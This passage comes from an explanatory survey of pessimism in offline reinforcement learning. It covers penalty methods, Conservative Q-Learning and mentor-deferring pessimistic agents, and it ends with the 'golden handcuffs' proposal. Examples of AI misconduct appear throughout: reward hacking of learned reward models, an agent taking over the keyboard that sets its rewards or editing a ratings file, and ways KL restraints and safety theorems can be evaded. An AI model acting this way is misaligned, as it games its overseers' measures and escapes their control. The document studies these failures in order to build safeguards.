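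*Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) calls this *spurious correlation*. The estimate for each action is right on average, but the agent tends to pick an action whose estimate is too high. An agent that could act would try the action again, see an ordinary reward and lower its estimate, but an offline agent can't collect new rewards to correct the error.

The errors grow when actions have lasting consequences. Under the Bellman equation, an action's value depends on the value of the best-looking action in the next state. If the record doesn't contain that action in that state, its estimated value is an extrapolation, and any overestimate passes back to earlier states. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, measured the overestimate on a simulated hopping robot. Even with the common safeguard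 of training two value estimates and using the lower one, the predicted value of the learned policy was about 26 trillion too high.

### Subtracting a penalty

The standard remedy is to subtract a penalty that is larger for actions with less data. A simple version subtracts c/√n from the average reward of an action tried n times, because the typical error of an average shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Suppose the record contains 400 trials of action A, with an average reward of 0.50, and four trials of action B, with an average of 0.70.

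| c | A: 0.50 − c/20 | B: 0.70 − c/2 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.70 | B |
| 0.4 | 0.48 | 0.50 | B |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.20 | A |
| 2 | 0.40 | −0.30 | A |

The agent switches where the two values are equal, at c = 0.20/0.45, or about 0.44. An action with no trials has an infinite penalty, so the agent never takes it.

The record doesn't determine whether c should be 0.4 or 1. If B's true average is 0.7, the agent with c = 1 loses 0.2 on average each time it acts and never finds out. If B's true average is 0.2, the agent with c = 0.4 loses 0.3 on average each time.

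Statistics can translate c into a level of confidence. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the chance that an average exceeds the true value by more than c/√n is at most e^(−2c²). This bound is 14% for c = 1 and 5% for c = 1.22, but 67% at the switching point. Someone still has to decide how much confidence is enough. The right c also depends on how many actions the agent chooses among. In the example with 101 actions, an agent with c = 1 still picks a worthless action almost every time, while c = 3 reduces the chance to about 4%.

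A prior can have the same effect as the penalty. Suppose the agent adds ten imaginary trials to each action's record. If these average 0.3, its estimate for B falls to 0.41 and it picks A. If they average 0.5, its estimate for B is 0.56 and it picks B. The penalty therefore acts like a prior belief that poorly known actions are probably worse than their records suggest.

### What the theory guarantees

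Jin and colleagues apply the idea to problems with many steps. Their algorithm, *pessimistic value iteration*, works backwards from the last step. At each step h, it estimates the value of every action a in every state s and subtracts a penalty Γ:

$$\hat Q_h(s,a)=\text{estimate}_h(s,a)-\Gamma_h(s,a).$$

The penalty must, with high probability, be at least as large as the error of the estimate everywhere. The learned policy then falls short of the best one by at most twice the total penalty the best policy would incur.

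The proof is short when there is only one step. The chosen action is worth at least its penalized estimate, which is at least the best action's penalized estimate. That is at most 2Γ below the best action's true value, so the bound doesn't depend on the penalties for the other actions. With c = 1, the agent in the example loses at most 0.1 if A is the better action. If B is better, the bound is 1, which is no guarantee for rewards between 0 and 1.

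The survey *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) explains that the record therefore has to cover only one good policy well, whereas methods without pessimism need it to cover every policy well. Jin and colleagues also prove that, for a class of problems called linear Markov decision processes, no method can have a much better worst case.

Their penalty is hard to use as it stands, however. Its scale is

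$$\beta=c\,dH\sqrt{\ln(2dHK/\xi)},$$

where d is the number of features that describe a state and action, H the number of steps, K the number of recorded runs and ξ the allowed chance of failure. The theorem leaves the constant c unspecified. If c were 1, then with ten features, ten steps, 1,000 runs and a 5% chance of failure, β would be about 390. Even an action that all 1,000 runs took at the same point would have a penalty of about 12, although the total reward can't exceed 10. The algorithm would cut every estimate to zero and have no basis for choosing. A designer who uses a smaller penalty gets a working agent but gives up the proof.

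The theory also assumes rewards between 0 and 1, which rules out very large losses. Suppose A has a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing 1,000 on each trial. There is a 67% chance that 400 trials include no such loss, and in that case A's average is still 0.50 and its penalty at c = 1 is still 0.05, although its true value is about −0.5. The penalty does not account for a disaster that is absent from the record, and neither does an ambiguity set that keeps a zero estimate at zero.

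### Conservative Q-Learning

Counting also fails when states rarely repeat, as with camera images. Conservative Q-Learning, the method of Kumar and colleagues, needs no counts. It trains a neural network to fit the record in the usual way, but adds a term that pushes down the values of actions the agent would choose and pushes up the values of actions in the record. A number α sets the strength of this term. In a problem with one state, the value of action a becomes

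$$Q(a)=\bar r(a)-\alpha\left(\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_\beta(a)}-1\right),$$

where r̄(a) is its average reward on the record, π(a) is how often the agent would take it, and π_β(a) is its share of the record.

In the earlier example, action B makes up about 1% of the record, so the penalty would lower the value of always choosing B by 100α. The policy with the highest penalized value always picks B if α is below about 0.001. It picks B 11% of the time at α = 0.01, 2% at α = 0.1 and 1.1% at α = 1, where it almost copies the record.

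This penalty depends on each action's share of the trials, not the number of trials. With ten times as many trials in the same proportions, the policy for a given α would be the same, but the switching point for the count-based penalty would rise from 0.44 to about 1.4. Kumar and colleagues prove that a smaller α is enough when there are more data, but the designer has to lower it.

They tested the method on standard records of simulated robots, with scores scaled so that random behaviour gets 0 and an expert about 100. The table compares it with soft actor-critic, a common algorithm without such a penalty, and with imitating the recorded actions.

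| Robot and source of the record | Soft actor-critic | Imitation | Conservative Q-Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, random policy | 11.3 | 9.8 | 10.8 |
| HalfCheetah, random policy | 30.5 | 2.1 | 35.4 |
| Walker2d, mediocre policy | 0.9 | 6.6 | 79.2 |
| Hopper, expert | 0.7 | 109.0 | 109.9 |
| Hopper, random policy and expert | 5.6 | 10.1 | 110.5 |

Conservative Q-Learning did better than soft actor-critic on 17 of the 18 records of this kind. The gains were small where the record came from a random policy, probably because such records cover many different actions. They were largest where the record mixed good and bad behaviour or came from a skilled policy that tried few alternatives. The method also underestimated values, as intended. For the hopping robot, its prediction was about 7 below the true value, while a version without the term that raises the values of recorded actions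 was about 157 below.

Kumar and colleagues fixed α by hand for Atari games. For the robots, an algorithm adjusted α during training to satisfy a constraint, so they had to choose the constraint's limit instead of α. *A Tutorial* (2025) notes that the training rule also departs from the theory, because it doesn't consider the whole range of value estimates that fit the data almost equally well.

### When pessimism is no better than other rules

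Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, studied rules that choose the action with the highest value of

$$\text{average reward}+\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt n}.$$

A negative α gives the pessimistic rule from the example, zero gives the greedy rule, and a positive α gives an optimistic rule that favours poorly known actions. For any α within a certain range, the worst-case regret is provably within a logarithmic factor of the best possible. The action with the fewest trials, B in the example, determines this worst case. A pessimist does badly if B is good and an optimist does badly if B is bad, so comparing their worst cases doesn't show which rule is better.

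Pessimism does well if the record covers at least one good action thoroughly, while optimism does well if it covers the bad actions thoroughly, because the agent then knows what to avoid. If the record thoroughly covers five of ten actions, chosen at random, the optimistic rule has the better guarantee only when those five are the five worst, a 1 in 252 chance. With two actions and one thoroughly covered, the chance is one half. Simulations with up to 100 actions supported this comparison, and pessimism did better on a growing share of problems as the number of actions rose.

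This favours pessimism when there are many actions, but Xiao and colleagues also prove that no rule comes close to the best possible regret on every problem. They can justify pessimism by dividing the regret on each problem by the difficulty of estimating the best action's value. A large regret then counts for less when the record contains few trials of the best action, which is where a pessimist does badly. Someone who worries about missed opportunities has little reason to accept this measure.

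### Policies that adapt after deployment

The agents so far follow a fixed policy after training, even when events contradict their estimates. Ghosh, Ajay and colleagues (2022), in *Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive*, argue that this is a bigger mistake than choosing the wrong degree of pessimism. Suppose a room has four doors, one of them unlocked, and the agent assigns a probability of 0.4 to one door being unlocked and 0.2 to each of the others. An agent with a fixed policy tries the most likely door again and again, so it escapes with probability 0.4 no matter how many attempts it gets. An agent that crosses off each door it has tried always escapes, after 2.2 attempts on average. No penalty on the estimates can make up this difference.

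Ghosh and colleagues prove that the best fixed policy can fall far short of the best adaptive one. In their driving example, the data consist mostly of trips on main roads, with a few on side streets that may be faster. A pessimistic agent stays on the main roads, while an adaptive agent starts down a side street and turns back if the traffic is bad.

One algorithm trains several value functions on the same fixed dataset, each representing a different guess about the world. During deployment, it gives more weight to those that predict events well. It was tested on mazes it had never seen.

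| Training mazes | Pessimistic agent | Adaptive agent |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 23% solved | 31% solved |
| 1,000 | 75% solved | 79% solved |

The second difference is about as large as the variation between runs. Ghosh and colleagues call the improvement on the standard robot tasks relatively minor, probably because the records for those tasks don't leave several distinct possibilities open. Adaptation also works only where the agent can recover from its mistakes.

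### Setting or removing the penalty

On a benchmark, researchers can run each trained policy in the simulator and keep the penalty that works best, but a hospital can't do this with patients. It can hold back part of its records to test predictions, but only for treatments that doctors gave. Ghosh and colleagues already noted that pessimistic methods are sensitive to the exact strength of the penalty, and studies from 2025 and 2026 have found no general way to set it. *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) fixes the level of pessimism at 1 in all its tests. A second parameter, which controls how far the pessimistic policy may be from the learned one, falls from 1 to zero during training, on the grounds that a better-trained agent needs less pessimism.

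Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, remove the penalty. They first show its drawback in a two-armed bandit. The data contain only plays of the first arm, which gives a reward of 1 with probability one half, and the agent then plays for 100 steps. They train several models of the rewards, which disagree about ten times as much on the unseen arm as on the familiar one. An agent with a large enough penalty on this disagreement always plays the familiar arm and gets a total reward of about 50. An agent with no penalty, trained to do well on average across the models, learns to try the unseen arm and then commit to the better one.

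Suppose the agent tries the unseen arm ten times and keeps using it if it pays more than five times. If the arm pays 90% of the time, the agent earns about 90. If it pays 10% of the time, the agent earns about 46, only 4 less than the cautious agent. The comparison would change if one of the ten trials could end the game.

The full algorithm, NEUBAY, trains the agent on simulated experience from an ensemble of learned models. When a model becomes too uncertain, the algorithm ends the simulation instead of subtracting a penalty. Long simulations reduce overestimation because the extrapolated value comes at the end, where discounting shrinks it. With a discount factor of 0.99, this value keeps 95% of its weight after five simulated steps and 8% after 256.

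Across 33 standard datasets, NEUBAY performed about as well as the leading pessimistic methods and set new best results on seven. On the realistic tasks, it did best where the recorded behaviour was poor, or was of medium quality and covered a moderate range of actions. These results weaken the case for pessimism as a default. But an agent without a penalty relies on its models to predict disasters, and if no model in the ensemble predicts a trap, the agent may enter it while exploring.

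Ghosh and colleagues expected no benefit from adaptation if the record contained no trips on side streets, whereas Ni and colleagues' agent benefited from an arm that never appeared in the record. The difference lies in the agents' hypotheses, since an agent will try an unrecorded action only if some of its models predict that the action is good.

The best degree of pessimism may also depend on the task the agent does after offline training. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares optimistic and pessimistic policies trained on four robot records, both when the agent continues with the same task and when it faces a new one. The results suggest that the better choice depends on the later task, so a designer can't settle it during offline training. *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning*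 (2026) argues on similar grounds that agents that will keep learning after deployment should finish training with several options still available.

### Pessimism about learned rewards

Developers of language models face a similar problem. They often train a *reward model* to predict which responses people prefer, and then train the language model to get high scores from it. The reward model is trained on a limited set of responses, so its scores for unusual ones can be far too high. Exploiting such errors is called *reward hacking*. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) gives an example that resembles the choice between A and B, where one response has a slightly higher but much more uncertain score than another. Standard training methods treat both scores as exact, so they favour the response with the higher score.

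The danger grows with the number of responses. In *best-of-N* selection, a model writes N responses and the system keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose all responses are equally good, and the reward model's typical error is 0.1, except on the 1% of responses that are strange, where it is 1. With N = 10, usually none are strange. With N = 1,000, about ten are, and the system picks one of them about 99% of the time.

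*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) subtracts λ times an estimate of the uncertainty from each score. With λ = 2 in the example, the best strange response typically drops to about −0.5 and the best ordinary one to about 0.1, so the ordinary one is usually chosen. The method again needs a value for λ and an uncertainty estimate that is high for strange responses. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) builds the pessimism into training instead. The reward model learns to give low scores to the responses that a policy would select using it, much as Conservative Q-Learning pushes down the values of the actions the agent would choose.

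More pessimism can also backfire. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) trained a language model, Qwen3-14B, on fixed preference data at three levels of conservatism. They then trained each version further against three small reward models and measured its true performance by its accuracy on school mathematics problems. The more conservative the first stage was, the more damage reward hacking did in the second. They fit a curve to estimate the best level of conservatism, and conclude that developers should calibrate conservatism instead of maximizing it. With only three levels, though, chance alone would produce this order one time in six.

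## An agent that plans for the worst of its likely models

A penalty on rarely tried actions depends on the data, so it can miss disasters that aren't in the data. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) presents an agent that guards against such disasters without a list of them. Like a robust agent, it plans for the worst case, but only among the models it considers most likely. When caution would stop it from acting, it asks a mentor.

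### Choosing which models to fear

The agent starts with a prior over a countable set of models of the environment. The models may include traps, and their predictions may depend on everything that has happened so far. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. At each step, the agent ranks its models by posterior weight and keeps the most likely ones until their total weight exceeds β, a number between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses. It then follows the policy whose worst value over the kept models is highest:

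$$\pi^\beta=\arg\max_\pi\ \min_{\nu\in\mathcal M^\beta}V^\pi_\nu.$$

Here 𝓜^β is the set of kept models and V is the value of policy π under model ν.

Suppose the agent has four models and two actions. The last two columns give the value of each action if the agent keeps taking it.

| Model | Weight | Running total | Familiar action | Untried action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
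| B | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.08 | 0.98 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| D | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.5 | 0 |

Model D matches A except that the untried action ends all reward forever. With β = 0.95, the agent keeps A, B and C. Across these models, the worst value is 0.4 for the familiar action and 0.6 for the untried one, so the agent takes the untried action. With β = 0.99, it must also keep D. The worst value of the untried action drops to 0, and the agent stays with the familiar one. An expected-value agent would take the untried action, which has an expected value of 0.80, compared with 0.52 for the familiar one.

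The agent always leaves out less than 1 − β of the total weight, so it keeps any model with a weight of at least 1 − β. Whether it keeps a less likely model depends on how the designer divides the possibilities into models. If the designer replaces C with 80 slightly different versions, each with a weight of 0.001, D moves up to third place. The agent with β = 0.95 now keeps D and refuses the untried action, although the total weight on disaster is the same.

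Experience can also bring D into the set. Suppose a mentor chooses the familiar action for long enough to rule out B and C. Models A and D predicted the same results, so D still has a thirtieth of A's weight, and their weights are now 0.968 for A and 0.032 for D. An agent with β = 0.97 would have ignored D at the start, but A alone now falls short of 0.97, so the agent includes D as well. Learning about the familiar action has made the agent more cautious about the untried one.

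### Asking instead of freezing

On its own, the agent with β = 0.99 would never try the new action, because D and A predict the same results until the agent tries it. Cohen and Hutter therefore let the agent hand any decision to a mentor. The agent has a second prior, over the policies the mentor might be following, and updates it whenever the mentor acts.

To decide whether to defer to the mentor, the agent draws one model of the environment and one model of the mentor at random, in proportion to their weights. It calculates the value the mentor would achieve if both models were correct, and defers if this exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random positive amount. That amount could, for example, be drawn uniformly between 0 and 2.

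In the example, the worst-case value at β = 0.99 is 0.4. Suppose the agent is sure that the mentor would take the untried action. If the agent draws model A, the mentor's advantage is 0.5, which exceeds the random amount 25% of the time, and the agent then defers. The chance of deferring is 15% for B, 10% for C and zero for D, so the agent defers on about 20% of steps overall. If the mentor then takes the untried action and receives any reward, that rules out D. The worst value of the untried action rises to 0.6, and the agent starts taking it on its own.

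The agent also defers to the mentor whenever every policy has a worst-case value of zero, which leaves a plain maximin agent with no basis for choosing. This can easily happen, because some feared events are unavoidable. If the set includes a model in which all rewards stop at the millionth step, then every action at that step has a worst-case value of zero. The mentor acts, a reward arrives, and the agent discards the model. The designer has to ensure that actual rewards never fall below some small positive number, and the agent then defers for this reason only a finite number of times. The agent in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) similarly defers to a mentor when its expected value falls to −1 or below.

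Cohen and Hutter assume that the true environment and the mentor's true policy are among the agent's models. They prove that, in the limit, the agent's own policy is worth at least as much as the mentor's and the probability of deferring to the mentor goes to zero. Both results hold with probability 1 for any β below 1.

The argument is by contradiction. Suppose the mentor's policy remained noticeably more valuable than the agent's own. The agent would then keep deferring to the mentor with at least some fixed probability, and would repeatedly observe the results of the mentor's actions. Eventually, all the models in its set would predict those results almost correctly. Even under the worst of these models, the estimated value of the mentor's policy would then be close to its true value, and the agent would follow that policy or a better one.

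The agent can surpass its mentor. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor flips a fair coin at each step to choose between "heads", which gives a reward of 1, and "tails", which gives 1/2. The mentor's policy is worth 0.75. With γ = 0.9, strict alternation is worth only 0.737 from any step where tails comes next, so it doesn't match the mentor. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent must therefore choose heads more than half the time in the long run.

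These guarantees are weaker than asymptotic optimality, which would eventually make the agent destroy itself or lose the ability to do so. They also don't bound how long the agent will take to match its mentor.

### Why the agent respects precedent

The main safety theorem concerns an *event* E, which is any condition that a program can check from the agent's history and its next action. E might be "the agent is about to delete the backups" or, in an example from Cohen's forum post on the paper, "Everyone is probably about to be dead." Under the theorem, if E has never happened, a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably won't be the one to make it happen. The designer doesn't have to define E or even think of it.

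The proof starts from the true environment, μ, and a model, μ_E, that matches μ until E happens and then gives a reward of 0 forever. Models of this kind also make AIXI dogmatic. Cohen and Hutter assume that the agent's set contains every model that a program can run within certain limits on time and memory. A program for μ_E only has to run μ and check for E at each step. If the check takes little enough time and memory, μ_E is in the set and has a positive weight. The ratio of its weight to the weight of μ is c_E.

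Until E happens, μ and μ_E give every observation the same probability, so the ratio of their weights stays at c_E. The weight of μ_E can therefore fall only if the weight of the true model, μ, falls too.

Misleading observations can lower the weight of the truth, but they are unlikely to lower it far. On average, the next value of the weight's reciprocal, one divided by the weight, equals its present value. If the reciprocal were the price of a share, nobody could therefore expect to profit by trading it. But if it had more than a 1 in k chance of ever reaching k times its starting value, someone could buy a share at the start, sell if the price reached that level, and profit on average. The chance must therefore be at most 1 in k. So with a probability of at least 1 − 1/k, the weight of the truth always stays above w(μ)/k, where w(μ) is its starting weight, and the weight of μ_E always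 stays above c_E·w(μ)/k.

As long as μ_E has a weight above 1 − β, the agent keeps it among the models it considers, so any policy that would cause E on the next step has a worst-case value of zero. The agent therefore avoids causing E, either by choosing another policy with a positive worst-case value or, if there is none, by deferring to the mentor.

Setting k = c_E·w(μ)/(1 − β) makes the lower limit on the weight of μ_E equal to 1 − β. The probability that the agent never causes E for the first time is then at least

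$$1-\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)}.$$

If the mentor would never cause E either, E will probably never happen.

The theorem has a useful consequence for agents that might seize control of their own rewards. Cohen and Hutter describe an agent that is unsure whether its rewards depend on how satisfied its operators are or on which keys someone presses on a certain keyboard. An expected-value agent might take over the keyboard to find out which is true. An agent that keeps both hypotheses expects the takeover to leave the operators dissatisfied, so the takeover's worst-case value is low. In his post, Cohen suggests that avoiding the takeover needs a much lower β than the theorem does, but he offers only an intuitive argument.

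### The price of the guarantee

Suppose that checking for E adds 20 bits to the program for the environment. Under a simplicity prior, c_E is then about 2⁻²⁰, or one in a million. If the truth starts with a weight of 0.5, a failure probability of 1% requires

$$1-\beta=0.01\times2^{-20}\times0.5\approx5\times10^{-9}.$$

The agent must therefore keep enough models to cover all but five billionths of its posterior. If the check needs 100 bits, the share it can leave out, 1 − β, drops to about 4 × 10⁻³³. A program that recognizes human extinction from a stream of observations would probably need far more than 100 bits.

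A starting weight of 0.5 is high, but the designer can get close to it by letting the mentor act for a long time first. Cohen and Hutter point out that the posterior after that period can serve as the prior. No such period can raise c_E, because the two models agree until E happens.

The extreme β delays learning less than one might expect when the agent can test its models. Suppose a false model starts with the same weight as the true model and gives each observation, on average, nine tenths of the probability that the true model gives it. An agent with β = 0.95 can drop the false model after about 28 observations, and one with 1 − β at 5 × 10⁻⁹ needs about 180. But no amount of evidence from familiar actions removes μ_E.

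One choice of β also covers many events at once, because the proof fails only if the weight of the truth falls too low, and that condition is the same for every event. The agent above therefore has a 99% chance of never being the first to cause any event with a c_E of at least 2⁻²⁰. There can be at most about a million such events, because their models must share a total weight of 0.5.

### Good surprises and other limits

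The proof doesn't depend on E being bad. An agent that runs a laboratory would avoid the first use of a new antibiotic for the same reason it would avoid the first release of a new toxin. If the mentor demonstrates the antibiotic, the agent learns that the first use did no harm. But "the second use" is also an event, and its program is only slightly longer, so a very pessimistic agent may need several demonstrations.

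Cohen writes that he doesn't know how useful the agent would be at a β high enough to trust. Rohin Shah, who summarized the paper for the Alignment Newsletter, concluded that such an agent might always defer to the mentor. The theorem rules this out in the limit, but the agent could take a very long time to get close to that limit. Cohen and Hutter expect a 99% pessimistic agent to outperform people, because people often miss patterns that their own observations make 99% certain. That is plausible, but the theorem gives no useful protection at 99%. With c_E = 2⁻²⁰ and w(μ) = 0.5, the bound at β = 0.99 is far below zero. An agent with 1 − β at 5 × 10⁻⁹ can rely only on patterns that are much more than 99% certain.

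A very high β also makes the agent take far-fetched threats seriously. Suppose a stranger demands money and the agent gives a weight of 10⁻⁸ to the hypothesis that refusing brings permanent ruin. This is more than 5 × 10⁻⁹, so the hypothesis is in its set, and refusing has a worst-case value of zero. Paying may be unprecedented too, and then the set probably also contains a model in which paying brings ruin. If it does, the agent asks the mentor. The stranger then has to persuade the mentor, who may be better at judging such threats.

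The guarantee depends on the mentor being safe, because the theorem doesn't limit what the mentor does, and the mentor can complete an event that the agent has brought close. Cohen and Hutter imagine an observer in the coin example who wants to know whether the choices come from a fair coin. Since the agent favours heads, the observer will eventually be 99% certain that they don't, whatever β is. If β is high, the theorem implies that the agent probably won't make the choice that first pushes the observer past 99%, so one of the mentor's fair coin flips usually will.

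The theorem also covers only the step on which E happens. Suppose the agent lights a fuse that burns for 500 steps before an explosion. With γ = 0.99, this plan can still be worth up to 0.993 under a model in which all reward ends at the explosion, so it looks almost harmless. When the explosion is due, every action has a worst-case value of zero and the agent defers, so the theorem is satisfied even though the agent lit the fuse. With a ten-step fuse, the plan is worth less than 0.1, and the agent would probably reject it. In his post, Cohen replies that "an action that will eventually cause E" is also an event, which happens when the agent lights the fuse. But checking for that event means predicting the future, which may take more computation than the agent's models are allowed.

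Those limits must also be wide enough to include the true environment, so the guarantee still depends on realizability. Wider limits cover more events but make the agent even harder to run.

Cohen calls the agent "definitely not tractable". The algorithm in the paper considers every possible history up to its planning horizon, which is 459 steps with γ = 0.99 and a tolerance of 0.01. Even with just two actions and two possible results, that makes about 10²⁷⁶ histories for each decision. Cohen suggests an approximation in which an adversary searches for a simple model that fits past observations but in which the agent's plan turns out badly. He acknowledges that any such shortcut could invalidate the safety results.

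### Restraining an agent with an imitation of its mentor

Developers of language models already try to keep their systems close to human behaviour. They train a base model to predict human text, then use reinforcement learning to increase a reward while penalizing the new model for departing from the base model. The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures, in *nats*, how much evidence an observer would typically get that the new model, not the base model, was acting. With a limit of 10 nats per conversation, the new model can do something in every conversation that the base model does in only one in e¹⁰, or about one in 22,000.

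*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) shows that this restraint can fail when the base model is a Bayesian imitator, which predicts what trusted people would do by averaging over many models of them. Even a good imitator gives some probability to actions those people would never take, and giving 1% to such an action barely worsens its predictions. But an agent that always takes the action then uses up only 4.6 nats of its allowed divergence from the imitator, and one that takes it 1% of the time uses up none.

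Their theorem uses the same construction as the one on precedent. For each model of the people, they build a twin that behaves identically until some unprecedented event and then follows a policy with nearly the highest possible reward. If the twin's program is Δ bits longer, its weight is at least 2^−Δ times that of the original, and this ratio stays the same until the event. After the event, the agent can follow the high-reward policy for the rest of its life with a total penalty of about Δ bits. If Δ is 20, the penalty is about 14 nats.

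In the pessimistic agent, the twin predicts no reward after the event, so the agent, planning for the worst, avoids the event. With an imitator, the twin is a permissive model of the mentor, and the agent looks for actions the imitator hasn't ruled out. More training data doesn't help much, because simple new events keep turning up. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has yet to happen grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

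They also tested whether a real language model could be exploited in this way. One copy of Mixtral played a teacher talking to a student, and another copy played the student. The teacher's reward depended on how positive a small sentiment-scoring program rated the student's replies. The teacher had a total budget of 10 or 20 nats for a conversation of 256 tokens, the word fragments that the model reads and writes. An empty reply counted as neutral and scored 0.5.

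With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. It used much of its budget on the first few silences, which made further silence likely under the base model, so continuing added little to the penalty. With 10 nats, it was silent only part of the time. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it rated the untrained base model above the 20-nat teacher in 89% of cases and above the 10-nat teacher in 85%. In longer conversations, the share of empty replies stayed about the same with 10 nats and rose with 20.

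Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would keep silent like this, so the trained model probably strayed further from people than it did from the model that imitated them. The experiment supports only part of the theory. Silence is simple for reasons unrelated to its reward, so the experiment doesn't confirm that the most rewarding policies are the simple ones. The harm was also mild, and the theorem assumes an ideal imitator that no developer can build.

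The proposed remedy is to make the imitator pessimistic. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes an imitator that keeps its most likely models of the person it imitates and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. Suppose one model gives three actions probabilities of 0.7, 0.3 and 0, and another gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The imitator takes the first action with probability 0.5, the second with probability 0.3, and never takes the third. With the remaining probability of 0.2, it asks the person what to do.

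If the true model of the person is among those kept, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the person does. Any agent within a given budget of the imitator is then within the same budget of the person. Actions the person would never take have zero probability, so no finite budget allows them. Cohen and colleagues summarize the change as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

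The imitator may not need to ask often. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda simulated a travel agency employee who passes on the restaurant preferences of three fussy clients. The clients quit if the recommendations stop matching their tastes. The imitator started with about half a million models of the employee. Over 20 runs, it asked 487 times on average in 32,768 steps, or for about 4% of the clients' requests, and no client quit.

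Nobody has found a practical way to build such an imitator for language models, so Cohen and colleagues could not test one. Their remedy also limits what the agent can achieve, and they expect it to be only modestly superhuman. In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, one commenter objected that the plan works only until someone wants an AI to do what people can't. Another replied that people who can extrapolate from past rewards to a new situation can probably extrapolate normal behaviour to it too. A further reply was that rewards may generalize further than behaviour. Someone could sensibly reward a cure for malaria even if they would never have taken the steps towards it themselves. A pessimistic imitator would have to stop and ask at each unfamiliar step, and the person might not know the answer.

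## An agent that expects losses it has never seen

The pessimistic agent is cautious because it plans for a worst case. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Aram Ebtekar and Michael Cohen, April 2026) describes a cautious agent that maximizes ordinary expected value. Ebtekar and Cohen change only the rewards it considers possible. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior also gives weight to worlds in which rewards drop to −L, where L is a large number that the designer chooses. The agent never receives such a reward, but no record of good rewards completely rules one out.

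### Little to gain and much to lose

Golden handcuffs are pay and benefits so generous that an employee won't risk leaving. Ebtekar and Cohen want to put an agent in the same position, because agents can earn high rewards in ways their designers didn't intend. Suppose an agent serves customers and earns 0.9 per step from their ratings. It discovers it could edit the ratings file, which might bring 1 per step forever. If it thinks the worst possible reward is 0, it will edit the file whenever it gives disaster a weight below 0.1. If the worst reward is −L, with L = 2²⁰ (about a million), the threshold from the two-action example falls to 0.1/(1 + L), or about 1 in 10 million.

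This comparison requires a routine the agent knows to be safe, which a new agent doesn't have. For all it knows, any action might lead to −L, so its expected value is low whatever it does, and someone else has to act until it has learned more.

### When a mentor acts

The agent has one or more mentors. Before each step, it calculates the expected value of its best policy over all its models, as if it would never hand over control. If this value is −1 or below, a mentor acts instead. No true reward is below 0, so the value can get this low only when the agent gives −L substantial weight.

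Otherwise the agent usually follows its best policy, but sometimes it follows a randomly chosen mentor for a while. In the version that Ebtekar and Cohen analyse, such a period starts at step t with probability t^(−1/3) and lasts (ln t)/(6(1−γ)) steps. With γ = 0.99, the probability at step one million is 1%, and the period lasts about 230 steps. Exploration alone therefore has mentors acting on about 70% of steps at that point, falling to 26% at step one billion and 4% at step one trillion.

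### How short a rule can single out this moment

A cautious agent has to recognize when a situation is new, but every moment is new in some detail. Ebtekar and Cohen measure novelty by *stopping complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest program that reads the history as it unfolds and halts at exactly the current moment.

Andreev, Posobin and Shen (2017), in *Plain stopping time and conditional complexities revisited*, explain the idea with directions to a driver on a long road. "Take the Nth exit" needs about log₂ N bits, so the millionth exit needs about 20. "Take the first exit after the first bridge" stays the same length however far away the bridge is. They don't allow "take the last exit before the bridge", because a driver at that exit can't yet know the bridge comes next.

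Suppose a laboratory robot has mixed the same chemicals thousands of times and then opens a ventilation shaft for the first time. The short rule "halt when the shaft first opens" picks out that moment. If the robot had mixed the chemicals once more instead, the shortest rule that picks out that moment might have to count the mixtures, which takes more bits.

The notion of stopping complexity comes from *Universal probability-free prediction* (Vovk and Pavlovic, 2016), which draws on Karl Popper's view that a scientific law must be open to refutation. The paper defines a law as the set of histories that would refute it, leaving out any history that continues one already in the set. The law "no swan is black" fails at the first black swan, so it also works as a rule for when to stop. A moment has low stopping complexity if a short law has just failed.

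Few moments can be simple in this sense, because each program halts at most once in any history. Andreev and colleagues show that fewer than 2ⁿ moments in a history can have a stopping complexity below n bits. For n = 10, that is fewer than 1,024 moments, even if the history never ends. Ebtekar and Cohen also use the *stopping probability* of a moment, the chance that a program written by coin flips halts at that moment. Over a whole history, these probabilities add up to less than 1.

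### Why one new event is enough

The agent's prior favours short programs, as AIXI's does. A short *wrapper* program can run a program for any ordinary world that fits the history alongside a rule that halts when some event E first happens. Until the rule halts, the rewards come from the ordinary world, and afterwards every reward is −L. Evidence can't distinguish the combined program from the ordinary world until E happens. The same is true of Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior, which uses a reward of 0 in place of −L.

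Every world in the prior has a twin of this kind. If the wrapper and the rule together take k bits, the twins always hold at least a 2⁻ᵏ share of the agent's weight. Call that share q. When E happens, the agent expects −L from then on with a probability of at least q, whatever it does next. It can expect no more than 1 otherwise, so its value is at most

$$(1-q)\cdot 1-q\cdot L=1-q(L+1).$$

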